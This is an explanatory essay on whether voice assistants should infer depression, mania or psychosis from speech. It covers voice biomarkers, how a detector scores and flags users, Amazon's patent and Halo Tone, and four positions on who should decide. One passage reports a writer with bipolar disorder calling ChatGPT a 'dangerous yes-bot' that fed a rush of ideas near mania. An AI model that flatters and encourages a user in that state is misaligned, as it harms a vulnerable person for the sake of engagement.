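# Should voice assistants infer mental state from speech, and who decides?

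## What speech can reveal to a machine, and what an assistant could do with it

Voice assistants are programs that people talk to and that answer aloud. They run on smart speakers, phones, cars and wearables, and they now include the voice modes of general AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Mental-state inference means estimating from speech whether a person has a psychiatric condition or is in an episode of one. It rests on the old clinical observation that people often sound different when they are ill. Research linking the acoustics of the voice to emotional states goes back to the early 1970s, according to Briganti and Lechien's *Speech and Voice Quality as Digital Biomarkers in Depression*. Researchers now use the term voice biomarker for a speech pattern that is a sign of a health condition.

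Most of the evidence comes from volunteers who knew they were being recorded and why. Results from an interview room may not hold in a kitchen, where a voice assistant hears short commands to set a timer or play a song, spoken over a running tap and sometimes by a guest.

### How three conditions sound

Clinical depression is a spell of low mood or lost interest that lasts at least two weeks, along with other symptoms such as poor sleep or trouble concentrating. The DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, lists nine symptoms and requires at least five for a diagnosis, including depressed mood or loss of interest. *Towards Interpretable Depression Detection* (Länzlinger, Müller and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into software. Depression can slow movement, thought and speech, and some people stop speaking altogether. The manual's description, quoted in *Speech and Language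 Markers of Bipolar Disorder* (Zaher, Ahrens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies, includes "slowed speech, thinking, increased pauses before answering", as well as speaking less, more quietly and in a flatter voice than usual.

Mania is close to the reverse. For days or weeks a person has unusual energy and an elated or irritable mood, sleeps little, and may spend or plan recklessly. Hypomania is the milder form. The manual describes manic speech as "rapid, pressured, loud and difficult to interrupt". In pressured speech, the person seems driven to talk, whether or not anyone wants to listen, and may make puns and irrelevant jokes. People who have manic episodes are usually diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and most of them have depressive episodes too. Clinicians call the well periods between episodes "euthymia".

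Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. A person may hear voices, hold fixed false beliefs, or think in a way that others cannot follow. Schizophrenia is the best-known diagnosis that involves psychosis, but severe mania and severe depression can also cause it. Clinicians listen for a loss of coherence, in which answers drift away from the question and sentences stop following from one another. They also listen for a flat tone, which is part of blunted affect, a reduced display of emotion. A patient may have either sign without the other.

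None of these signs is specific to one condition. *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care* (Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues, 2026) links a narrow pitch range and frequent pauses to both depression and blunted affect, and lists psychosis, mania and attention-deficit disorder as states in which speech becomes less coherent. Zaher and colleagues add that medication, education and native language may affect the features that software measures, and that most of the bipolar studies do not explicitly account for them. A listener who knows the patient can allow for some of these factors, but software needs data about the person to do so.

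### A diagnosis, an episode and an emotion

A system could try to estimate a person's diagnosis, current episode or emotion from their voice, and it would need different evidence for each. For example, a woman diagnosed with bipolar disorder at 25 has that diagnosis for decades, including the years when she is well. She might have a manic episode that lasts three weeks, or be furious with her landlord one evening and no longer angry by bedtime. To detect the diagnosis, researchers compare people who have it with people who do not. To detect an episode, they do better to compare the same person when ill and when well. A single sentence may be enough to detect an emotion.

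Developers conflate emotion with mental illness partly because recordings of emotion are easier to get. Länzlinger and colleagues wanted to check that their system would register a sustained depressed state and ignore a brief dip, so they spliced together clips from the Toronto emotional speech set, in which actors perform emotions, and treated some stretches as "depressed". The test shows how the software responds to a change in vocal style, but not how it would respond to an illness.

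*Amazon’s Accent Recognition Technology Could Tell the Government Where You’re From* (The Intercept, 2018) reports that Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, said nothing in US law protected data about a person's mood. Health information is subject to separate rules. So the legal treatment of a recording could depend on whether a company labels its software's output "low mood" or "depression", even if the same software produces both labels.

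### From an utterance to a flag

Suppose a user tells a bedside speaker, "Set an alarm for seven. Actually, I don't know, make it nine. I'm not really doing anything tomorrow." Länzlinger and colleagues built a system with homes in mind and described every step, so it is a useful example of what could happen next.

The microphone turns sound into numbers, commonly 16,000 a second. One program finds the speech and discards the rest. Then another cuts the speech into 25-millisecond frames, takes several measurements from each, and summarises them over ten-second windows, one of which the request about the alarm would barely fill.

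These measurements are the acoustic features, which describe how someone speaks:

- Pitch is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. Its average matters less here than its range, since a narrow range is what a listener hears as monotone.
- Jitter is the small variation in length from one vibration to the next. In a voice at 200 vibrations a second, each lasts 5 milliseconds; if neighbouring vibrations differ by 0.05 milliseconds on average, jitter is 1%.
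- Shimmer is the same kind of variation in loudness. High jitter and shimmer make a voice sound rough or unsteady.
- Pause measures count the silences and time them. Researchers usually take them together with the rate of speech.
- Spectral measures describe how the energy of the voice spreads across low and high frequencies. The commonest, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, compress the shape of that spread into a short list of numbers that reflects the form of the throat and mouth.

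Länzlinger and colleagues expect depression to narrow pitch range, lengthen pauses and raise jitter and shimmer. Other states affect the same measures. Lyberatos and colleagues analysed recordings from a stress experiment with 65 participants and found lower jitter and shimmer in stressed speech than in unstressed speech. A user who is both depressed and under stress might therefore have unremarkable jitter and shimmer.

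Speech recognition produces a transcript, which software uses to compute linguistic features, or measurements of what someone says. The simplest features are counts of certain kinds of words. Two of the eighteen words in the alarm request refer to the speaker ("I" and "I'm"), and heavy use of such words is one of the better-known correlates of depression. Other features measure the variety of vocabulary, the complexity of sentences, and the balance of positive and negative words. To estimate coherence, a program converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how similar each sentence is to the one before it. The alarm request is only three short sentences, so it gives these methods very little text to analyze.

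*Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) analysed recordings of ordinary primary care visits and found more self-referring pronouns and more negative and sad language in visits with depressed patients. The doctors in those visits also said "I" more often. Some of the signal in the combined transcripts may therefore have come from the clinician's speech, which would be absent when someone asks a voice assistant to set an alarm.

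Many newer systems don't use named features. A large neural network, trained beforehand on many hours of speech, converts the recording into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that captures whatever was useful in training. Embeddings can capture patterns nobody thought to define, but clinicians can't tell what any single number measures. For this reason, Lyberatos and colleagues used 82 features that people can interpret. Across their datasets, when each group of features was used alone, the group covering pitch, loudness, pauses and rhythm did best and voice quality did worst, but no group was sufficient by itself.

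The next step turns features into a score. Suppose that the average pitch range in some reference group is 60 hertz, with a standard deviation of 15, and that this speaker's range is 30. The speaker is two standard deviations below average. Because a narrow range counts towards depression, the software flips the sign and records +2. It combines such values into a score for each symptom, then smooths the scores over time:

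smoothed score now = (1 − β) × new score + β × previous smoothed score

With β at 0.9, a previous value of 0.2 and a new score of 0.8, the result is 0.26, so one bad window moves the average only slightly. Länzlinger and colleagues liken this to the two-week rule in the DSM-5. The comparison is generous, because at that setting the average reaches back only about ten windows, or less than two minutes of speech.

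The last step is to apply a threshold. If a smoothed score exceeds a set value, the system counts that symptom as present, and if enough symptoms are present, it raises a flag that the person may be unwell. The design uses the DSM-5 rule of five symptoms out of nine, but it covers only four from speech, since a microphone cannot readily pick up symptoms such as a change in appetite. Speech alone can therefore never satisfy the rule. A commercial system would more likely apply one threshold to one overall score, and somebody would have to choose that threshold. A lower threshold catches more people who are ill but also bothers more who are well, and no measurement can determine how to weigh one against the other.

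So far, the system only demonstrates a method. In interviews with 64 people, most of the expected links between features and symptoms were in the predicted direction, but none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Software can compare a person's speech with the general population's or with that person's own speech from a month earlier. Comparing people with themselves avoids treating a naturally quiet monotone as a symptom, but it requires the company to keep a long-running profile of each user's voice.

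### Models that need no detector

A voice assistant can become sensitive to tone even if nobody set out to build a detector. Older assistants converted speech into text and composed their answers from the words alone, so they lost the speaker's tone. Newer models take in the audio itself. In training they learn to continue spoken conversations, and because people answer a shaky voice differently from a cheerful one, tone helps the models predict what comes next. *TASTE2* (2026), a report on a speech model, cites an earlier system called ProsodyLM that learned to pick up on emotion and emphasis from pretraining alone.

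Some developers offer the ability as a feature. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes "affective dialog", a setting that adapts Gemini's response style to the speaker's expression and tone. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* ties the setting to an older model, a native-audio version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It says the setting does not apply to the newer Gemini 3.8 Live, but does not specify how that model treats tone by default.

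*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether voice models adapt their replies to a speaker's tone. It used neutrally worded sentences, each delivered by speech software in two contrasting styles. For example, a user might say that the city plans a new mall near their house, first in a happy voice and then in an angry one. A suitable reply would share the user's pleasure in the first case and ask what worries them in the second. Most of the models tested, including ChatGPT's voice mode, failed to adjust properly and often inferred the speaker's state from the words rather than the voice. Further training on the task improved the replies considerably, which suggests that the weakness lay in the training data rather than the technology. The test predates Gemini 3.8 Live.

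*TASTE2* cites another benchmark, EchoMind, in which models could perceive a vocal cue and still fail to respond fittingly, so a poor reply does not prove that a model missed the cue. This complicates the regulation of mental-state inference. A detector has a score that an auditor can log and a threshold that a regulator can dispute, but a general model may treat a flat, halting voice differently without producing a score or threshold.

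In the primary care study, GPT-OSS, a general language model, got the best results from reading the transcripts with no training for the task, beating models the researchers had trained specifically to find depression. A company whose assistant runs on a capable language model may therefore already have a rough depression screen, and would only need to write a prompt to use it.

### Five numbers for judging a test

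Five measures appear repeatedly in research on these systems. The examples in the table all use the same imaginary group of 1,000 users, 100 of whom are currently depressed.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of the tested population that has the condition at the time | 100 of 1,000 users are depressed: 10% |
| Sensitivity | The share of people with the condition whom the test flags | The test flags 71 of the 100: 71% |
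| Specificity | The share of people without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged | The test leaves 666 of the other 900 alone: 74% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged people who have the condition | Of 305 people flagged, 71 are depressed: 23% |
| AUC (area under the curve) | The chance that the system scores a random affected person above a random unaffected one | At 0.80, the affected person scores higher in 80 of 100 random pairs |

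The sensitivity and specificity in the table are close to measured values. Briganti and Lechien list 71.3% and 73.5% for the largest study in their review, in which 14,898 people recorded themselves on their own devices.

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because it summarises performance over every possible threshold, it is useful for comparing systems, but a user cannot work out from it how likely a particular flag is to be right. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, which changes with the base rate. Briganti and Lechien report a value of 0.54 for one smartphone study, so just over half of the people it flagged were depressed. But 240 of its 263 participants had a history of depression. The value would be lower among ordinary owners of a smart speaker, fewer of whom are depressed at any one time.

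Many papers also report plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. A useless system can score well on this measure. For example, a program that never flagged anyone in the imaginary group would be 90% accurate.

### What an assistant could do with a flag

The mildest response is to do nothing, though the company may still either delete the score or keep it. Stored data can end up outside the company. The Intercept reported in November 2018 that a New Hampshire judge had ordered Amazon to turn over recordings from an Echo, its smart speaker, in a murder case.

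The next use is adaptation, in which the assistant changes how it behaves towards the user. It might speak more gently, keep its answers short, ask how the person has been sleeping, or query a large purchase at three in the morning. The user may never notice, which makes adaptation easy to live with but also makes abuse hard to spot, because choosing to advertise something when the user's mood is low is also a form of adaptation.

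The assistant could also suggest help, such as a helpline or a visit to a doctor. Alexa, Amazon's assistant, has done this for years when users raise the subject. An undated VentureBeat article describes it giving a suicide prevention number to people who say they want to kill themselves, and a different number to people who say they are depressed. The article also describes a hypothetical Alexa that knows a user's normal voice and speaks up when the user does not sound well. This would be a bigger step than answering users who have, in effect, asked for a reply, because an unprompted suggestion reveals that the assistant has been assessing the user.

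The next step is escalation, in which the assistant reports its concern to another person or service. The least intrusive option is to tell a contact the user chose in advance, perhaps a sister or a close friend. But the user may regret the choice once they are ill, or may have fallen out with that person since. A more intrusive option is to alert a clinician, who can at least weigh the flag against what they know of the patient, or an emergency service, which may send strangers to the door. Some companies might have their own staff review a flag first, in which case an employee the user has never met reads or hears the conversation.

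This order ranks the responses by how far the information travels and how hard it is to take back. It is a fair guide to how intrusive they are, but adaptation fits awkwardly because it ranks near the bottom even though it is the response users are least able to detect and refuse.

### How the question reached consumer products

Amazon brought the idea to public attention with a patent it applied for in March 2017. Patent Leaderboard's page on Huafeng Jin lists it as US patent 10,096,319, "Voice-based determination of physical and emotional characteristics of users", dated 9 October 2018, with Jin and Shuo Wang as inventors. The text, as quoted in Ars Technica's *Amazon patents Alexa tech to tell if you're sick, depressed* (2018), describes an assistant that analyses pitch, pulse, voicing, jitter and harmonicity to detect states such as joy, anger, sadness, fear, boredom and stress. It would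 learn each user's normal state to detect an "abnormal" one, and tag the recording with these conditions. It would also detect coughs and sniffles.

The stated purpose was to choose what the user hears next, including advertisements. In the patent's example, someone with a sore throat is offered cough drops with one-hour delivery. The passages that Ars Technica quotes mention sadness and crying but no psychiatric diagnosis; the word "depressed" comes from the magazine's headline and summary. Critics also raised depression, out of concern for how companies could exploit it. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told The Intercept that no regulation would stop a company from marketing to a woman it knew to be depressed and prone to binge shopping. Amazon replied that its patent applications explore possibilities and "do not necessarily reflect current developments to products and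 services".

Amazon still released a product, though a more limited one. In May 2019 the Los Angeles Times article *Amazon working on wrist device that could detect human emotion* (2019) described a project code-named Dylan that was already in beta testing. On 27 August 2020 Amazon (2020) launched Halo, a wristband with two microphones and a feature called Tone, which rated the "energy and positivity" in the wearer's voice. Amazon presented Tone as a way for customers to learn how they sounded to others. It named no illness, but it sold Tone as part of a health service and suggested that the results could show how stress affected emotional well-being.

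Tone's safeguards addressed several of the complaints about the patent. Tone worked only after the wearer had created a personal voice profile, and the band had a button that turned the microphones off. The wearer's phone analysed short samples of speech and then deleted them, so nobody, including the wearer, heard them. Amazon ended support for the whole Halo line on 31 July 2023 and told customers it would delete any remaining health data after 1 August. Every Halo feature ended together, so the closure is weak evidence about whether people wanted Tone in particular.

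The company had not dropped the idea. In January 2023 it received another patent, *Emotion detection using speaker baseline* (Bone, Wang and Rozgic, 2023), on comparing a person's speech with their neutral voice. By then the industry was moving towards models that take in sound directly. In November 2025 Google began a wide release of an updated Gemini Live, its conversational assistant for phones. Android Authority judged that the update ran on such a model (*Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human*, 2025). A model that receives audio directly can register how a person sounds without the voice profile that Halo's owners had to create before Tone would analyse them.

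## Four positions on whether to infer, and who should decide

People who have argued about whether an assistant should draw conclusions from how its user sounds fall into roughly four groups. The grouping is loose because some people fit two of the groups and few were writing about voice assistants in particular. Several of the best statements of these positions concern smartwatches, phone apps or compulsory treatment in hospital.

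| Position | Should an assistant infer mental state? | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and respond | Yes, and it should act on what it finds | The company that makes the assistant |
| Only within care | Only as part of medical care, with a validated tool and a clinician to follow up | Health regulators and clinicians |
| Only on the user's terms | Only what the user has agreed to | The user, while well |
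| No inference | No | Lawmakers, by means of a ban |

### Notice and respond

This argument starts from undetected illness. A nurse can take a patient's blood pressure in a minute, but will usually learn that the patient is depressed only if someone asks and the patient answers frankly. Grace Chang made this point to a committee that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the regulator of medical devices, at a public hearing on 6 November 2025 (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting Announcement*, 2025). Chang was the founder and chief executive of Kintsugi, a now-closed Californian company whose software looked for signs of depression and anxiety in 20 seconds of speech.

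Chang, in *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, told the committee that doctors screen for mental health conditions in only 4% of US primary care visits. "There's no vital sign for mental health," Chang wrote. "What if voice could be that missing sign?" The software would run in the background during a telehealth call and give the clinician "a gentle cue" to explore further. Chang described it as "invisible to the patient" and presented this as an advantage, because the patient has no form to fill in and the clinician loses no time. The slides do not mention asking the patient's permission.

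Chang urged the FDA not to wait for a perfect tool. If the software gave no verdict in 35% of cases and a usable one in the other 65%, doctors would still get about 15 times as many usable screening results as they do now. That figure is roughly 65% divided by 4%, so it assumes the software would run at every visit. It also doesn't measure how many patients would get better.

In the slides, Chang also questions the standard used to test the model. Kintsugi had tested it against the SCID-5, an interview in which a clinician works through the diagnostic criteria, and Chang gives a kappa of 0.28 in connection with it. Kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement, so 0.28 is low. The slide is terse, but the point seems to be that no model can look perfect against a standard on which clinicians themselves disagree. Chang's evidence from practice is one customer,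 a behavioural health platform that reported a 19-fold return on its investment and whose clinicians called the software a "sixth sense".

The discussion did not concern home voice assistants. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). But the argument extends easily to voice assistants. If doctors miss depression in patients who come to see them, they also miss it in people who stay away, some of whom talk to a phone or a speaker every day. Developers have noticed this too, and Dan McQuillan, a critic of such projects, quotes two of them in openDemocracy's *Mental health and artificial intelligence*. The head of Sonde Health, whose voice screening was meant for any device that people talk to, said, "We're trying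 to make this ubiquitous and universal." Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, spoke of building "digital smoke alarms for people with mental illness".

One of the most detailed designs for an assistant of this kind is UbiMyTherapist, short for "You Be My Therapist", from the University of Ottawa in Canada. The university's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI* introduces it with the idea of a smartwatch that could "offer support before you even thought to ask". The reason, according to Popa (2026) in *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds*, is that with existing mental health chatbots "the user has to reach out first", and people in distress often find that hard.

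*Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution* (Al Ghoul, 2026), the doctoral thesis behind the project, describes how the assistant would work. Wearable devices would measure the user's pulse and other bodily signals throughout the day. One model would estimate emotion from those signals, a second from the tone, pitch, rhythm and intensity of speech, and a third from the user's written words. The system would keep a history of these estimates alongside the user's diagnoses and medication, and a language model would use all of this to write its replies. If the assistant detected distress, it would start a conversation. It might talk a driver through a short breathing exercise, or propose a longer session to someone at home.

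The prototype Al Ghoul tested did much less. It handled only text and waited for the user to write first. Twenty-four volunteers played three fictional patients, whose emotional histories Al Ghoul had simulated to fit the script. They compared the full system with three simpler versions and rated it highest on all five questions, including empathy and personalisation. Much of the gain over plain GPT-4o came from instructions to behave like a therapist, which alone raised the average rating for therapy-style conversation from 1.25 to 3.38.

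The study is evidence that people prefer replies that take account of their recent mood and medical history. It did not test whether the system can detect distress, or whether anyone welcomes an unprompted conversation about it. In the university's article, Al Ghoul says the results confirmed that "integrating real-time emotional context makes a real difference", but the trial used invented emotional context. The thesis is clearer about this, and also reports that the model that reads emotion from the pulse did only moderately well on people whose data was not used in training. Al Ghoul trusts bodily signals more than the voice, because people can more easily mask how they sound.

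One argument for this position applies to mania but not to depression. A person with depression may know that something is wrong but lack the energy to seek help, while a person in a full manic episode often feels better than ever. Nautilus described a phone app under development at the University of Michigan that would listen for early vocal signs of a mood episode and warn users with bipolar disorder while they could still take the warning seriously. Once people become manic, the article explains, "their insight is gone", and they can lose jobs and relationships. An assistant that waits for a request for help may therefore respond too late to prevent those losses.

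There is also a moral comparison with a friend, who will usually do something on hearing someone fall apart. Columbia Political Review's *You’re Absolutely Right*, an opinion piece about text chatbots, complains that they imitate the talk of a friend or therapist but lack the inclination and the means to bring in professional help. It likens refusing to correct this to letting a blind person walk off a cliff. The comparison with a friend is strongest for people who already confide in an assistant and weaker for someone who only asks about the weather.

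In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026), experts tried EmBot, a chatbot that starts a conversation when a wearable detects stress. Several saw promise in it but also wanted it to consider where the user was, what they were doing and how they had slept, and to explain itself, for example by mentioning a raised heart rate. Explanations would be harder to provide with a voice assistant. Users can check whether their heart rate rose because they had just climbed stairs, but it is more difficult to check a claim that they sounded flat, and a neural network's score may come with no explanation at all.

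The position depends on the software working on ordinary speech and on people benefiting from having their mental state noticed. It also requires users to trust the company, because nobody else is present when the assistant decides to speak up.

### Only within care

Noticing distress is most useful when somebody is ready to respond. Researchers at Stanford University and a telehealth company built Crisis-Message Detector 1, a program that scans patients' messages for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or violence and moves the worrying ones to the front of the queue. Stanford Medicine's *Going beyond 'How often do you feel blue?'* reports that waiting times for people in crisis fell from nine hours to less than 13 minutes. The program scanned text from existing patients, and crisis specialists were there to answer the queue, whereas a smart speaker in a private home has no such queue.

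People who would confine mental-state inference to medical care regard it as a step in a diagnosis, comparable to a blood test. A doctor orders the test, the laboratory uses a validated method, and the doctor interprets the result alongside everything else known about the patient. On this view, an assistant that tells a user, unprompted, that they may be manic skips all of these safeguards.

Some of the people who build the tools agree that the software should not act alone. Ehsan Adeli, who develops sensing systems at Stanford, expects AI to give psychiatrists more objective measures than a questionnaire does. But Adeli told Stanford Medicine that AI is not ready to be "the sole decision-maker", and added, "nor should it be in the future". The second half of the remark implies that better accuracy would not change Adeli's mind.

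Restricting inference to medicine would not necessarily reduce it. Adeli's own project would fit hospitals and care homes with microphones, thermal sensors, and floor sensors that measure how people walk, to find residents who are hallucinating or at risk of suicide. That is far more surveillance than any smart speaker does. Supporters would answer that a hospital has staff to respond and professional rules to restrain them. The Stanford researchers also differ about the future. Betsy Stade, who has built models that predict depression and anxiety from speech, also sees promise in fully automated therapists that could treat huge numbers of people cheaply.

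Critics on this side mainly target consumer apps. Zoha Khawaja, a health researcher at Simon Fraser University, warns that companies already sell apps that judge "mental fitness" from short voice samples, and that they avoid the rules for medical devices by describing the apps as wellness products. Amazon's Halo wristband was a broadly similar product. Stubbs (2025), in *Pressing need for ethical and regulatory oversight of therapeutic voice AI*, reports Khawaja's concern about "therapeutic misconception", in which a user believes that an app has diagnosed or treated them when it hasn't.

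Khawaja thinks the danger is greatest for vulnerable people who may have no access to ordinary care. Chang's argument for detection would reach the same people if it extended beyond the clinic. Both sides therefore appeal to people without a doctor when they argue over whether to put a detector in the home.

Khawaja asked 13 people, including clinicians, ethicists and patients, who should decide, in several rounds of surveys. Ten (77%) supported using voice AI to improve patients' outcomes, and twelve (92%) agreed that healthcare or governmental organisations should set the rules for it. The panel was small and its members had a stake in the subject, so the results reflect informed opinion and are weak evidence of public opinion.

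Some 83% of the panel's participants would hold healthcare practitioners accountable when a voice tool causes harm. But Khawaja herself calls it unrealistic to expect already overburdened clinicians to carry the ultimate responsibility, and she recommends that developers, regulators and healthcare providers share it. Clinicians' limited time is also a weakness in the position as a whole, because if every flag needs a clinician, no more people can benefit than clinicians have time to see.

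The three psychotherapists and two counsellors who assessed UbiMyTherapist also came close to this position. After reading transcripts from Al Ghoul, they gave the full system the best overall score but insisted that it should complement therapy. Most would recommend such a tool for use between sessions, on certain conditions. They worried about privacy, and some warned against relying on data from wearables. The current assistant decides for itself when to intervene, but Al Ghoul now suggests that later versions could serve as a clinician's companion and summarise how a patient has been between appointments.

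### Only on the user's terms

A woman who has had four manic episodes knows things about the fifth that a company or a new doctor doesn't. She may know that it will start with three nights of poor sleep, that she will ring old friends at midnight, and that she will deny being ill. She may want somebody to watch for these signs. She may also want to choose who watches, and to exclude her employer, her mother and Amazon.

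Psychiatry has a tool for such wishes, the advance directive, in which a person states while well what should happen if they become ill. In a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, the person consents in advance to treatment that they expect to refuse once ill. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, the signer cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it. Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives, but German law does not.

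Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, explain why someone might sign an advance decision. A person who knows that mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage may find it most rational to let people they trust enforce treatment, however traumatic that will be. The authority comes from the patient, and the clinician and the relative only carry out the patient's instructions.

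Many people with bipolar disorder agree. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in the UK who reported a diagnosis, of whom 463 (82%) supported such directives. Most supporters said that illness distorts their thinking so much that their refusals should not count. One wrote, "I don't want anyone to listen to me when I am unwell," and would be mortified to see an advance plan overruled. Another, who said "It gives back the power to me," had already given staff permission to detain them if necessary.

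Another 65 people (12%) rejected the idea, and their reasons are relevant to any assistant that would hold users to an earlier choice. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," with a right to make bad decisions. Another described mania as a happy and productive time and expected that no psychiatrist would accept that view. Others said that plans go out of date. One had controlling relatives and feared what might follow from a permanent commitment.

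The survey asked about attitudes to treatment and did not ask about microphones. Someone who would let a nurse they know overrule them in a crisis has not also agreed to let a speaker listen to them every day between crises. The survey is limited even as evidence about treatment. The researchers invited some 20,000 people on a charity's mailing list, and fewer than 6% completed a questionnaire. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have nudged respondents towards yes.

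*Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence* (Mouchabac, Adrien and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to software. In its scheme, the patient and clinician agree on the signs of relapse that matter for this patient. The patient then chooses which signs the software will monitor, what data it may use and what it will send to whom, and can also choose "no AI intervention at all". A voice assistant user, for example, might let it track how fast they talk but not what they say, and tell a sister but not an employer.

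The same paper warns that software with detailed information about a patient might start to infer what the patient would want now, and that clinicians might come to prefer its inference to the patient's own words. An error could then reinforce itself, and the patient's real preference could be permanently rejected. An assistant that learned to discount its user's objections as symptoms would have the same fault. Partly for this reason, Mouchabac and colleagues hold that AI must only support the people who make the decision.

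Small projects show that some people with bipolar disorder will accept monitoring they control. In *Acoustic and Natural Language Markers for Bipolar Disorder*, participants managed a speech-recording app on their own phones and did not find it intrusive, even when it recorded spontaneous conversation. In *Experience of Using a Smartphone Mood Relapse Warning Application among Patients*, Lin and Chiou (2022) interviewed 15 outpatients about an app that tracks location, sleep, mood and voice pitch, and the patients reported both good and bad experiences. All of these people had volunteered, so their reactions are a poor guide to how someone would feel on discovering that a smart speaker had been listening for signs of relapse.

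In *Is This Mania, What I Have, Or Is This Superintelligence?*, Parrott, a writer with bipolar disorder, describes brainstorming with ChatGPT one morning and wondering whether the rush of ideas was inspiration or the start of an episode. An earlier psychotic break had ended with Parrott running into the New Mexico desert. Parrott calls ChatGPT a lifeline during depression but a "dangerous yes-bot" near mania, and now sets the terms of its use with three personal checks: whether sleep is steady, whether a burst of work leaves energy for the next day, and whether ChatGPT leads back to other people or away from them.

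Parrott never says whether an assistant should run those checks itself. It could, since it would know about a conversation at three in the morning. But "engagement is the business model," Parrott writes, and a spiralling user still counts as an active user. With that incentive, the company behind the assistant is badly placed to decide when a customer has talked for long enough.

Everyone who holds this position agrees that the choice belongs to the user, but they disagree about what to do when the user's choices conflict. Suppose a man tells his assistant in March to alert his brother if he sounds manic, and in June, talking very fast, he tells it to stop. Most of the supporters in the survey by Gergel and colleagues would presumably follow the March instruction. Those who rejected self-binding would follow the June one, because they think a system that keeps running after the user tells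 it to stop is no longer on the user's terms.

### No inference

On 18 June 2021, two European bodies recommended a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions, with exceptions for certain well-specified uses in health and research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the European Union's national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021*, on the first draft of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, describes such use of AI as "highly undesirable".

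The opinion contains little reasoning about emotion in particular, but the surrounding paragraphs raise two objections, one about reliability and one about dignity. On reliability, the regulators wanted to ban AI systems "whose scientific validity is not proven", and gave the polygraph as an example. On dignity, they objected to letting a computer classify people and predict their behaviour in disregard of their free will. They wanted intrusive systems that affect human dignity prohibited outright, whereas the draft only classed some of them as high-risk. Better science could eventually remove the objection about reliability, but not the one about dignity.

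The exception for health means that a clinical tool that guesses that a patient is depressed might escape the ban, while a speaker that guesses that its owner is sad in order to choose a song would not, even though depression is a more intimate thing to know. The regulators address this by attaching conditions to the exception, including safeguards and "purpose limitation", the rule that an organisation may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for another. On a strict reading, a company could not run a depression detector for health reasons and pass its output to its advertising sales team.

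EDRi's *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines* welcomed the opinion. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, had been calling for a ban on what it terms "so-called 'emotion recognition'", with the inner quotation marks showing its doubts about the science. It also argued that existing privacy law, though strong, leaves loopholes that only new legislation can close. People who hold this position want elected lawmakers to decide once for everybody, because they do not trust companies to restrain themselves and do not expect individual users to be able to refuse.

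McQuillan takes the argument further in an essay written as a poem, asking, "Why go to all this trouble when we could do the listening ourselves?" He answers that mental health services are shrinking while demand grows, and that machines are cheaper than people with time to listen. Chang treats the same shortage as the reason to build the software, but McQuillan thinks the software would make it easier to leave the shortage as it is.

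McQuillan's main example is Samaritans Radar, an app that a British suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. Someone who signed up received an email whenever a person they followed on Twitter posted one of a list of worrying phrases. The people being assessed had not agreed to it and did not know about it. A stalker or a bully could sign up as easily as a friend. He reports that many people with mental health problems, who had used Twitter to support one another, said they would leave the site or fell silent. If the same thing happened with assistants, a detector would drive away some of the people it was meant to find, and those who stayed would learn to watch their tone at home.

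McQuillan objects to a detector more strongly the better it works. The reasoning draws on "epistemic injustice", a philosophers' term for giving someone's word less credit than it deserves. Suppose a patient tells a doctor that she is well and a voice detector scores her as ill. If the detector has a poor record, the doctor will probably believe the patient. If it has an excellent record, she will have a hard time being believed, even when she is right, and she cannot find out from a neural network what she would need to rebut. McQuillan foresees patients "whose words count for little". Being disbelieved is more serious in psychiatry than elsewhere in medicine, because a doctor who does not believe a patient may be able to treat her by force.

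Accuracy also makes the output more valuable to other people. Critics of Amazon's patent worried about advertisers, who would gain little from a detector that was no better than guessing. McQuillan asks when listening apps will become compulsory for people in psychological care, given that British law already lets doctors impose treatment in the community. He offers no evidence that anyone plans this, but argues that a tool that works tends to be used in ways its first users did not agree to.

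McQuillan does not demand a complete ban. He concludes that if such systems are to exist, people who use mental health services must have a say in them from the start. He also says people who live with distress are best placed to shape their own care between episodes. On that point he is close to those who want the user to set the terms.

### Products that could satisfy two camps

People who disagree about principle can still accept the same device, such as Kintsugi's software. It ran unnoticed and gave an unrequested warning, which is what people who want assistants to notice and respond would want, but it sent the warning to a clinician who could follow it up. Chang even used the other camp's language, telling the FDA committee that AI is "not replacing clinicians" but amplifying them. If the clinic told patients about the software and let them refuse it, people who care most about the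 user's terms might accept it too. The EDPB and EDPS would at least have considered it for their health exception.

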